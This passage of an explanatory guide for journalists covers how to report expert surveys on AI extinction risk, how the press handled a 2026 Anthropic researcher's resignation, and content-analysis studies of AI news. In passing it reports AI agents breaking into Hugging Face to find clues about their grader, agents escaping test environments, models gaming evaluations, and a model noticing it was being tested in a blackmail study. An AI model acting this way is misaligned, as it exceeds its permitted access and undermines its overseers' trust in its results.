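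Researchers answered both surveys before AI agents broke into Hugging Face or solved famous mathematical problems, so a story in late 2026 should present the results as past opinion. Several newer surveys each define catastrophe differently. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a panel of AI experts questioned in May and June 2026. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports the results of an MIT panel of 272 experts, published in June. The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed national security professionals. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites the forecasting site Metaculus.

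| Who answered | What counts as a catastrophe | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's AI experts | AI causes the deaths of over 10% of humanity within five years | By 2100, a median of 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid |
| MIT panel | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy | Over 10% likely within five years for 18 of 24 kinds of risk |
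| National security professionals | At least 10 million deaths | 40% of them put the chance at 5% or more |
| Metaculus users, March 2026 | Human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 | About 3 percentage points from AI |

Definitions of catastrophe differ widely. The MIT panel would call a $100 billion loss a catastrophe, while the Forecasting Research Institute used the same sum as one threshold for a much smaller "harm event", which its experts thought 62% likely by 2050. The headline "Experts fear AI catastrophe" would be accurate for either, but readers would probably take it to mean the end of the world.

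The institute's 10% also needs to be reported as conditional on rapid progress, meaning AI that can match or surpass the best humans across mental and physical tasks by 2030. The slow scenario, in which AI remains a capable assistant, seems harder to believe after autumn 2026, but the experts answered before then.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on 7 November that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in the newest survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development. This result measures support for a policy, not how likely the researchers think catastrophe is. A researcher who thinks catastrophe is 2% likely could still want to slow down, and one who thinks it is 20% likely could oppose a slowdown because they believe it won't work.

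All these results depend on who chooses to answer. Before a Harvard event on existential risk, attendees gave a mean estimate of 50.5% on a question adapted from Grace's survey. They were worried enough to attend, so their answers are weak evidence of what other people think.

### How far apart the experts are

Christiano's warnings attracted attention partly because he had not been among the most pessimistic. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as a longstanding believer that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. In November 2026 he told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. Christiano worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that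 models are learning to game the grading. The agents that attacked Hugging Face for clues about their scorer fit that description, but gaming a test is much less serious than taking over the world. Christiano gave no percentage for "high risk", and a reporter shouldn't supply one from his 2023 numbers or replace "takeover" with "extinction".

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan published "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" the same month. Reporters who need a sceptic often call Kapoor or Narayanan, but in this essay the three writers call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research. They don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks that a computer can check and its results on open-ended ones, and they expect the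 pace of human and organisational change to determine how fast AI affects the world. They want to reform institutions, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

Reporters could compare these two positions without asking for a probability. Christiano's timetable becomes easier to believe if AI systems improve as fast on open-ended work as they have in mathematics, while Kapoor and colleagues look right if the gap persists. But their argument about slow institutions is weaker against a system that acts without permission, since OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face without the company having to adopt them.

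Some researchers reject talk of extinction. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in Noema in 2023, calls extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely because such a system would face many physical limits and people would have several chances to intervene. One of its four authors was a Google vice president and the others worked at Mila, the Montreal institute that Yoshua Bengio founded, so a researcher's employer is evidently a poor guide to their views.

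A 2023 editorial in Nature objected that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build one, which helps technology companies and weakens the case for regulating them. That may be true, but it has no bearing on whether the danger is real. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, who described themselves in Scientific American as sceptics, looked for ways AI could kill everyone. They concluded that it would be very hard but not impossible, and that nuclear weapons wouldn't be enough. Their standard was total extinction, so a nuclear war that killed billions would not have met it.

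### False balance without a consensus

Reporters know false balance best from climate change, where for years many stories gave a climate scientist and a denier equal time although nearly all the evidence was on one side. Experts have reached no such agreement about the risk of extinction from AI, but equal time can still mislead. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of the risk as 99.9% and Yann LeCun's as below 0.01%. Viewers of a debate between the two would not learn that the median researcher in 2023 said 5%.

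Counting experts' answers isn't much better. The Conversation asked five experts whether AI poses an existential risk and reported that three had said no. Even if 70% of all experts would say yes, most of a random five would say no about one time in six. A yes-or-no question also hides how likely each expert thinks catastrophe is, since someone who puts the risk at 2% could honestly give either answer. The article did print each expert's reasons and disclose that one of them had worked on a project with OpenAI funding, which helped readers judge the answers for themselves.

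Nobody is an expert on the whole question. An engineer who trains frontier models knows a lot about what the next one may be able to do, a biosecurity specialist knows whether a stolen pathogen could kill everyone, and neither necessarily knows how governments would react. Even AI researchers may not have studied the argument they are asked to judge. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that only 21% of the AI experts surveyed had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that gaining resources and surviving are useful for many different goals, though 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Reporters should ask which part of the argument a person has worked on, and quote them on that part.

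Company insiders have an advantage because they see new models months before anyone else. They also own shares, and some joined Anthropic because they were already worried, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. O'Donovan and colleagues recommend scepticism towards anyone with a political or financial stake in the assessment. Outside academics usually have less at stake, but they may be judging older systems. In the London survey, about the same share of people in industry and in universities named existential risk as their main worry, which counts against the idea that only people selling AI take the risk seriously. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 of 25 researchers from laboratories and universities ranked the automation of AI research among the gravest risks. They were chosen for their knowledge of the subject, so their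 views can't be taken as representative of the whole field.

An UnHerd article sensibly argues that when eminent experts disagree about their own subject, the right response is uncertainty, and that uncertainty about a possible catastrophe is frightening in itself. Its example is 1933, when physicists were dismissing atomic energy as moonshine. The example is a little too convenient, since few people remember the many dismissals that turned out to be correct. But a reader who isn't sure whether the risk is 1% or 20% has learned something true about the debate.

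Even in a short article, a reporter can convey that uncertainty in a few sentences, such as "Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, thinks there is more than a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone by 2036. This is his personal judgement, and nobody can measure the risk. In a 2023 survey, half of AI researchers put the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power at 5% or less, while more than a third put it at 10% or more."

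## One story followed through: the Anthropic resignation of September 2026

Hubinger gave his estimate in reply to a colleague who had just quit. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. On 8 September 2026 he announced his resignation in seven posts on X and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Five days later the first post had 169 million views.

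### From the thread to the backlash

Earlier resignations over safety had drawn far less interest. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 got 6.1 million views, and that Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 got about 1 million in two days. Two posts are a rough measure, and Leike was better known than Sharma, but the figures suggest that attention to extinction risk had faded since the 2023 statement, before the summer's break-ins revived it.

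Coxon's story appeared in the Wall Street Journal 18 minutes before it appeared on X, according to the technology blogger paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*. Coxon had given the newspaper an exclusive, as Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* pointed out. The Journal's article, which the Greek newspaper To Vima also carried, described an industry rushing to build AI systems that can improve themselves and might escape its control.

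In the thread, Coxon wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" this decade. He said senior people tone this down for the press but admit their fear in private. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but kept going because they didn't expect anyone else to act responsibly. He suggested that a temporary ban on improving AI models might be necessary and urged other researchers to call for different conditions.

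Hubinger replied within an hour and a half that Coxon was correct. Two more Anthropic researchers, Joe Benton and Samuel Marks, then supported the account. Benton called it "broadly accurate", and Marks wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned (Constantin, 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*).

By Wednesday the story had moved beyond technology. Coxon told Axios he had left two months before he would have received his first Anthropic shares. Anderson Cooper interviewed him on CNN that night. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2026), though paddo notes that Sanders was already drafting one. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for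 an international treaty. A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop".

On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". They agreed mostly about the danger. Coxon had raised the possibility of a ban on improving models, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". When asked whether he had any concerns about AI, President Trump said he had none.

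The criticism had started by then. The psychologist Gary Marcus published a rebuttal of the CNN interview on 10 September. On 15 September the security blogger Hamiel called the extinction claim "absolutely preposterous" in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory* (2026). Karl Bode attacked the press coverage on 24 September. In October a professor of communication argued in Fortune that such warnings help sell AI.

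Journalists often used the view count to show how many people had heard the warning. X can count the same account more than once, so Constantin was wrong to equate 100 million views with "100 million people", and Lichtenberg with 100 million accounts. The count is also for the first post, which doesn't mention extinction. On 10 September that post had about 150 million views, while the post about AI killing everyone had 24 million in the copy that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced. Hubinger's reply, which quoted the post about AI killing everyone, had 37 million. Many people who saw the resignation on X must therefore have learned about the extinction claim from someone else, often a journalist.

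### Why this post spread

Lichtenberg offers two explanations. The first is that Americans had already turned against the AI industry for other reasons. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 64% of respondents said it wasn't a good thing to build data centres rapidly, and 77% worried about higher electricity rates. The second is what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, then repeat it, so that others hear it more often. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience isn't evidence for or against him.

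The data-centre explanation is weaker, because someone angry about an electricity bill has no particular reason to fear extinction. Coxon credited timing, and pointed to recent cases of AI agents escaping their test environments. Those cases gave people a real example of developers losing control of a system. paddo thinks the replies mattered most, because nobody senior at Anthropic said Coxon was wrong and the head of alignment science said he was right. These explanations are compatible, and nobody can separate their effects, because the break-ins, the public anger and the colleagues' support all came at the same time.

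### How outlets framed the resignation

Fortune alone told the story in several ways. Nolan (2026) reported it as news in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*. Lichtenberg treated it as a puzzle about public attention, and Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that Coxon hadn't told anyone what to do.

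Other outlets also made different stories from much the same facts. The main news report in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) presented the resignation as a safety warning. Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), in The Next Web, focused on competition between companies. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher's Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* emphasised the consequences for Anthropic's business. Fox News' column *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee's viral post* (2026) was largely about the media.

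| Story | Its wording | Main problem in the story |
|---|---|---|
| The Philadelphia Inquirer | AI models "could become too powerful to control" | The technology |
| Axios, first story | "Anthropic insiders warn" | What AI developers believe |
| Stanciuc | "not hypocrisy but a trap" | Competition between companies |
| Forlini | "What are we supposed to do about it?" | The missing remedy |
| The Information | "potentially complicating" the share sale | Anthropic's business |
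| Fox News | "a tidal wave of media coverage" | The press |

Stanciuc's story explains the most, and it appeared less than eight hours after the thread. Stanciuc points out that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate against the pressure of a race in which each company expects a less careful rival to overtake it, but never called the work fake. Readers could therefore understand why people who fear a technology would keep building it. Stanciuc does exaggerate in places, calling Hubinger a "serving executive" though he leads a research team, and describing his statement as "unprompted" though he was answering Coxon.

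Forlini's headline complaint is only partly fair, because Coxon had mentioned a possible ban on improving models. But Coxon gave no details, and Forlini was right that a reader couldn't tell which project to stop or which law to pass. Forlini's stronger point is that Coxon published no emails, documents or specific examples of negligence. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz made the same criticism, and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon was "not blowing the whistle" on either company.

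Axios nevertheless called Coxon a "whistleblower" in the headline of its interview, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026). A whistleblower normally reveals hidden wrongdoing, so readers will expect evidence that Coxon never claimed to have. He said in the interview that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he worried about what the pressure would lead to. He also told TIME that no single breakthrough had made him leave, according to The Bhutanese's reprint, *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*. These statements are compatible with his accusation of irresponsibility if he thinks that racing towards superintelligence is itself irresponsible, but Mills could have asked him whether he does.

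Reports also usually explained too little about Coxon's job. He helped make models more capable and didn't work on alignment. The Information's newsletter *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw* called Hubinger "another Anthropic AI safety specialist", which makes Coxon sound like one too. Coxon's work gave him a good view of how fast the models were improving and what his colleagues thought about it, but no special knowledge of whether an AI system could kill eight billion people.

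Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, makes this distinction well and complains that the media rarely do. He accepts Coxon as a witness to what people at the two companies think, but doubts that those people understand war, politics or how hard it would be to exterminate a species. He also defends Coxon against false claims about his career and an unsupported accusation that he was a Democratic operative. Marcus's headline is weaker, because it denies that AI is "going to" kill everyone by 2030, when Coxon had said only that people believe it could.

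A possibility can easily turn into a deadline when people repeat it. The physicist Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, notes that putting a date on a warning adds a separate claim, because AI systems could have dangerous capabilities by 2030 even if nobody has deployed them and they haven't defeated every safeguard by then. In its headline, Zeteo promised nine experts warning that AI could kill everyone "very soon", but Hubinger, whose estimate had given Coxon the most support, was talking about the next ten years.

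On television, the subject changed from the companies' race to how people might die. According to the Fox column, Coxon mentioned hacking, persuasion and bioweapons in one appearance and asked viewers to imagine a million drones activating at once. He told Ari Melber of MS NOW that it could be "lights out" for humanity, and told Bret Baier of Fox News that there was "hard proof that we don't know how to control" very intelligent systems. The July break-in proves that OpenAI failed to control some of its agents during a test, but it can't show whether a future system could carry out an attack with a million drones. Viewers needed an explanation of how one could lead to the other, which a short interview seldom has time for.

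Later in September, some journalists examined the coverage itself. *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate*, from the public radio programme On the Media, described the argument as "feverish" and looked at where the idea of extinction had come from. In the Irish Times, Linehan asked whom readers should believe. Readers can accept Coxon's account of what his colleagues fear while rejecting their forecast, as Marcus did.

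### Checking Karl Bode's criticism

Bode (2026) was the harshest of the journalists who attacked the coverage, writing in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* that the press had spent weeks falsely telling the public that software had "gained human-level awareness" and was about to kill everybody on the planet.

The main news stories didn't report that. The Journal wrote about systems that might improve themselves and escape control, and the Inquirer about models that "could become" too powerful. Open Magazine's *'AI could kill us all'* told readers that companies may not know how to control "what comes next". All three describe a danger from future systems that doesn't depend on a machine being conscious. Bode names only one outlet, the New York Times, and the words quoted from it, "rebellion" and "change everything", are about Coxon, not about awareness in software.

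The closest match to Bode's description is Coxon's remark in the Axios interview that models "know when they're being tested" and think about it. Researchers do find models writing that a situation looks like a test, as Claude Opus 4 did in the blackmail study. A reader could take "know" to mean human-like awareness, and Mills could have added a sentence to prevent this. Bode's broader complaint about excess has more support, since posts with no new evidence about AI led to a great deal of coverage.

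Bode also wrote that Coxon spoke up long after he had "made a small fortune". Coxon told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and that employees don't own any of their shares until they have stayed for six, so he left with none. But he still has equity in OpenAI, where he started working in 2023. That stake may have made him a small fortune, but Bode gives no figure to show that it did.

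Forlini's version is also slightly wrong. She wrote that Coxon "gave up his shares", but he resigned two months before he could have owned them. That is still a real sacrifice, and he can't profit from a rise in Anthropic's share price through that grant. He does have a stake in OpenAI, and a story that praises him for leaving Anthropic's equity behind should mention it. But it would be hard to argue that this stake explains his warning, because he accused OpenAI by name of the same irresponsibility.

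Bode correctly reported that Coxon had spent four months at Anthropic, but used this to suggest that Coxon barely knew the industry and left out his more than two years at OpenAI. Other critics shortened his time at Anthropic. The political scientist Ian Bremmer wrote that Coxon had reached his conclusion "after six weeks on the job", according to *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026). paddo, citing the Daily Caller, says Coxon joined in July, which doesn't fit the four months that Coxon gave Axios. People who had been at Anthropic much longer confirmed the most important part of his testimony, so it doesn't depend on any of these dates.

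Bode gives another reason to distrust Coxon. On Fox News, Coxon said Trump could make a good deal with China and agreed with him that "global warming doomsday scenarios were overplayed". Bode calls this climate change denialism. In the quoted words, Coxon rejects extreme forecasts, not the existence of climate change, though in the same reply he endorsed a president who does dismiss the problem. The remark may be a reason to doubt Coxon's political judgement, but it doesn't affect whether he correctly reported what AI researchers believe.

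"Nothing changed," Bode concluded, adding that no AI company was really slowing down. This was fair as a description of the law, since Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced their bill later that month but it has not passed. The claim about companies was too absolute. On 30 November, Amodei announced in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Bode might still call this trivial, with some justification, because forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

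### Are such warnings marketing?

Coxon wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", which suggests he expected the accusation. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, answers that a warning can be sincere and also work as advertising. Serazio jokes that a system that could end civilisation could surely handle some work emails. Investors have put enormous sums into AI companies and need to believe that the technology is extraordinarily powerful.

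Critics often combine two versions of this argument. In the stronger one, the company wants the warning published because it will help sales. Coxon's thread doesn't fit that version, which implies that both he and Anthropic should have gained from it. He accused the company of irresponsibility, suggested a ban on the work that brings in its money, and left before any of his Anthropic shares had vested. Hubinger then admitted that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence, which a company that sells itself on safety would be unlikely to want in the news.

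Anthropic's behaviour doesn't fit a planned campaign either. According to paddo, Anthropic told CBS in an official statement that it had some of the industry's strongest safeguards, while OpenAI declined to comment to three outlets. *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*, published by the marketing trade site ContentGrip, treated the episode as a public relations failure in which Anthropic lost control of its safety story. The Information reported that the warning might complicate the company's planned sale of shares to the public.

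The weaker version is that warnings help sell AI whatever the speaker intends. This is more plausible but much harder to test. Serazio treats the fears of Coxon and Amodei as part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not", so evidence that they are sincere can't count against this version. Testing it requires a prediction about buyers or investors, for example that companies that read an extinction warning will become more willing to pay for AI than similar companies that don't.

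Serazio's own research gives a reason to doubt the argument. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment. In the examples he gives, AI organises a book club and writes a child's fan letter. The commercials present the technology as helpful and harmless. If fear of extinction sold subscriptions, AI companies would presumably use it. The argument may still apply to investors, who want evidence that the technology is powerful more than they want reassurance.

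Marcus similarly claims that venture capitalists "toss in billions more" each time someone warns that AI will kill everybody. Investment and warnings have both increased over the past decade, but rapid progress in AI could explain both. Anthropic's initial public offering went ahead on 19 November and was the largest on record, as the Associated Press reported in "Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever". The warning didn't stop investors from buying, but nobody knows whether they would have paid more or less without it.

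The Fox column asks why companies that are so worried don't simply stop. Many readers will take their failure to stop as proof that the fear is fake, but it doesn't show whether the fear is real. A company that is lying would keep building, and so would a worried one that believes a worse competitor will take its place.

Some opponents of AI regulation say the warnings turn people against AI products, the reverse of Serazio's claim that they help to sell them. Fortune (2025) reported that in November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist advising Trump, blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires. A warning could frighten voters and attract investors at the same time, so a reporter who quotes either accusation should ask which audience the critic means and what evidence there is of the effect.

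### The public relations allegation

Critics also questioned whether Coxon had professional help. The technology publication Pirate Wires has alleged a link between a public relations firm and the publicity around his resignation. No one with first-hand knowledge seems to have confirmed this, and neither Coxon nor the firm appears to have responded publicly.

There is better evidence that Coxon prepared for publicity. He spoke to the Journal before he posted, and sceptics found that three accounts discussing AI policy had shared the thread within 15 minutes. paddo reads the timing as an ordinary press embargo, like those academic journals set for new papers. Coxon then spoke to Axios, Wired, TIME and CNN in quick succession. A publicist would have made this easier, but he could have done it without one because newsrooms wanted to interview him.

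Some people went further and suggested that the thread's popularity was manufactured. The newsletter Obsolete replied that no such campaign could produce more than 100 million views in a day, because if it could, the AI industry would have used one to improve its own image. That is a good argument against the whole audience being fake, but it doesn't rule out a publicist helping the thread get its first attention.

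If a firm did help, the important question is who paid it. A payment from Anthropic would be strong evidence for the marketing theory, while one from a campaign group would support Sacks's complaint about organised advocacy. If Coxon paid the firm himself, that would show only that he wanted people to hear him, which was already obvious from his posting. If reporters repeat the allegation without saying who paid, readers are likely to assume whichever answer they already suspected.

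## What studies of the coverage have measured

Karl Bode and the other critics of the Coxon coverage argued from examples. Examples can't show whether news about AI is mostly alarming or mostly flattering, because there are plenty of articles of both kinds. To find out what is typical, researchers code a sample of articles by fixed rules and count the results, a method called content analysis. Some studies find hype in the coverage and others find caution, in large part because they use different rules.

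### How a content analysis works

In *Covering AI in Danish business*, Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg (2026) studied how Danish media wrote about AI in Danish companies during 2025. They searched a news archive for articles with "AI" or "artificial intelligence" near the top, a word for business, and a sign that the story concerned Denmark. The search returned 1,203 articles, 14 of them behind a paywall. They reviewed the other 1,189 by hand, rejected 608 as irrelevant and 83 as duplicates, and kept 498.

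Small differences in search terms change which articles a study includes. A search for "AI" also returns articles that mention Air India or contain a journalist's initials, while a search for "artificial intelligence" misses every article that uses only the abbreviation.

The coders then need rules. In the Danish study, an article counted as positive if its headline and subheading mainly presented AI as an opportunity or a solution, and as negative if they presented it as a problem or a threat. To test whether different people would apply such rules the same way, the three coders separately coded the same ten articles. On a five-point scale of tone, all three agreed on only 25% of the articles. Agreement improved when they cut the scale to positive, neutral and negative and tried again. But the second trial was easy because it used the same ten articles, which they had discussed in between.

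The percentage of articles on which coders agree overstates their reliability, because some agreement happens by chance. If two coders each tick "mentions extinction" at random for one article in ten, they will agree on 82% of the articles (0.9² + 0.1²) without reading any. Many researchers therefore report Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected from chance. If the coders instead read the articles, still tick one in ten, and agree on 91%, they disagree on 9%. Chance would give 18%, so alpha is only 0.5. An alpha of 1 is perfect agreement, and researchers usually hope for at least 0.8.

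Perfect agreement between coders only means that the rules are clear. The Danish codebook gives "Missed robot gains are costly in the construction industry" as an example of a negative headline, although the complaint is that builders use too few robots. Of the 27 articles about companies with little or no AI, 78% were coded as negative, and these made up about a fifth of all the negative articles in the study. Some of the 21% of coverage coded as negative was therefore closer to promoting AI than criticising it, though readers who see only that figure will probably assume it was criticism.

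### Software as a coder

Larger studies use software because a few people can't code a hundred thousand articles by hand. Many older programs group words that tend to occur together and rate the tone of each group. *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) compared this method with coding by eleven trained people. The software and the people both coded AI coverage published between November 2020 and November 2022 in eight newspapers from the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland.

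Both the people and the software identified progress, meaning AI's practical uses and dangers in everyday life, as the leading frame. The people found that articles using this frame mostly favoured AI, while the software found the opposite. The two methods also gave different results for the economic frame. The software could not account for context, so it could misclassify a favourable article about a program that catches cancer early because such an article contains many negative words.

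The human coders and the software also disagreed about who was speaking. The coders attributed 62.6% of the interpretations of AI to journalists and 3.2% to politicians. The software put journalists at 14.6% and politicians at 32.8%, which made politicians appear to lead the debate, because it counted people named in the articles even if they had said nothing about AI.

Newer studies use large language models, which handle context much better but still need checking. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort the harms described in news from 27 countries. Two of the researchers first sorted 1,060 of these harms by hand and agreed closely (alpha = 0.97). GPT-4o put 155 of the 1,060 in a plainly wrong category. The researchers therefore kept only six of their twelve categories, those in which the model found at least 70%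 of the cases that people had found (its recall). For some of those six, only 60% to 65% or so of the model's own labels were correct (its precision).

Such a model can still produce a roughly accurate total. With a recall of 70% and a precision of 65%, it would find 70 of 100 real cases and add about 38 false ones, for a count of 108. But the errors may not cancel out equally well in Kenya and in Canada, so comparisons between countries are less reliable than the worldwide figure.

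### Three American newspapers before ChatGPT

For *Disappointment or hype?*, Lilla Vicsek, Katalin Feher and Dennis Nguyen had graduate students code 208 articles published from July 2021 to June 2022 in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal. Benefits were more prominent than costs in 46% of the articles, and costs were more prominent in 37%.

Vicsek and her colleagues nevertheless call the tone cautious, because they define hype narrowly, as grandiose language, such as comparing AI to the mastery of fire, combined with a rise in the amount of coverage. Few articles used such language, and it usually took up a sentence or two connected with someone from the industry. Disappointment was more common. More than half of the articles mentioned AI's shortcomings, and some were entirely about failed promises, such as IBM's for its Watson system. Only five of the 208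 articles mentioned mass job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence.

The overall lead for benefits depends heavily on the Journal, which published 100 of the 208 articles. Benefits dominated in 58% of the Journal's articles, compared with 38% at the Times and 29% at the Post. If each newspaper had the same weight, benefits would lead by only about 42% to 40%.

The study found that benefits dominated in 71% of articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, compared with 12% of articles that quoted nobody with a stake. The choice of story could produce much of this gap, even if developers also persuade some reporters to be optimistic. A reporter writing up a product launch is likely to quote the developer, while one investigating a biased algorithm is likely to quote its critics.

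Of the articles that quoted only the developer, 21% still focused mainly on drawbacks, because the journalists supplied the criticism themselves. The share was 38% at the Times and 7% at the Journal.

João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied a longer period, June 2020 to September 2023, which includes ChatGPT's first ten months. *Less hype, more drama*, from the University of Manchester, summarises their findings on the *New York Times*, *De Volkskrant* in the Netherlands and *Folha de S.Paulo* in Brazil. Coverage in all three newspapers expressed fascination with the new systems but also described struggles over them among governments, companies, experts and citizens. The recurring theme was "open-ended technological inevitability", the idea that AI will change everything, though nobody knows how.

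Counting positive and negative articles would not show whether they present AI as inevitable. An article that compares AI to nuclear weapons is negative, but it may still leave readers thinking that nobody can stop the technology. Magalhães argues that journalists served the interests of large technology companies by presenting AI as inevitable, and that they should have given more space to people who call for radical resistance. The second claim is a political judgement, and someone can accept the finding about inevitability without it.

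### Which dangers make the news

The study by Allaham and colleagues is the best available test of the complaint that the press is obsessed with extinction, at least up to October 2024. They started with more than 1.2 million links to English-language articles published since January 2022, narrowed them to national news outlets, and were able to download 42,853 articles. Using GPT-4o, they identified 16,312 that described negative effects of AI.

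| Kind of harm | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, including lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, including privacy and bias | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, including over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Unsafe content, including sexual deepfakes | 8.3% |
| Existential, including loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Extinction and loss of control account for 7.2% of the articles that report harm, and about 2.8% of all the AI articles the researchers downloaded. They were roughly one-seventh as common as societal harms. The figures don't measure how prominent the articles were, so a front-page story about the 2023 extinction statement counts the same as a paragraph near the bottom of a business story. They are also averages over nearly three years, including the months before most reporters had heard of the subject.

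The share of articles that mentioned existential risk varied somewhat by region and by the outlet's politics. It was 9.0% in Europe and 6.7% in North America. Across all regions, it was 9.1% in right-wing outlets and 6.8% in left-wing ones.

A second paper, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), looks more closely at American politics. It sorts 7,893 articles about harm, from 69 American outlets, into seven categories. GPT-4o did much better with these simpler categories, scoring 0.90 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall. The researchers took each outlet's political leaning from the website Media Bias Fact Check.

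| Harm in the article | Left-wing outlets | Right-wing outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Misuse by malicious people | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Right-wing outlets wrote more about discrimination than left-wing outlets did, but they often meant discrimination against conservatives, or Google's Gemini depicting America's founders as people of colour. Left-wing outlets wrote about mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour, and about a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error. Coverage of misuse differed in a similar way, with right-wing outlets fearing a "leftist agenda" and left-wing outlets a far-right one. Percentages alone would not have shown that the two sides used the same category for nearly opposite complaints.

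Right-wing outlets covering the safety of AI systems themselves tended to write about catastrophe and loss of control, while left-wing ones wrote about chatbots with crude safeguards. The right-wing figures come from only about 460 articles, so one prolific website could have shifted them noticeably.

Both papers by Allaham and colleagues leave out most articles behind paywalls. For the second, they could download only 17.5% of the articles they had selected. Vicsek and her colleagues used three newspapers that charge readers, so these studies cover largely different parts of the American press.

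### Are North American newspapers unusually worried about AI?

In *The Many Morals of AI*, published in October 2026, Piper and Pearman compared twelve English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Their search for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" found 48,201 articles published between 1 January 2022 and 9 September 2024. They asked GPT-4o to name each article's three central topics and kept the 8,924 articles where AI was one of them. For comparison, they added 4,000 of the rejected articles, 1,000 from each region, which brought the dataset to 12,924.

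Piper and Pearman studied the lesson each story teaches, which they call its moral. They had GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash each write a one-sentence moral for every article, reduce it to at most three keywords, and rate the tone as positive, neutral or negative. They counted an article as cautionary if any of its keywords was on a list of thirteen that included "risk", "safety", "ethics" and "privacy".

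North American articles about AI were the most cautionary. Their keywords tended towards scepticism, greed and exploitation, while keywords in articles from elsewhere tended towards progress, prosperity and cooperation. This could mean that North American journalists are especially worried about AI, or that they write gloomily about most things. Piper and Pearman used the comparison articles to tell these explanations apart.

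| Estimated chance that an article is negative | About AI | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 33.1% | 40.8% |
| The other three regions | 12.8–14.7% | 14.9–24.5% |

North American articles about AI were less negative than the comparison articles from the same newspapers. The gap in negativity between North America and the other regions was about as wide for the comparison articles as for the AI articles. If North American newspapers had been especially negative about AI, the gap should have been much wider for the AI articles.

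North American articles about AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary lesson than articles from elsewhere. When Piper and Pearman adjusted for the articles' tone, the gap fell to 5.0 points, so differences in tone account for about two-thirds of the original gap. The adjusted gap stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 points when they left out each newspaper in turn.

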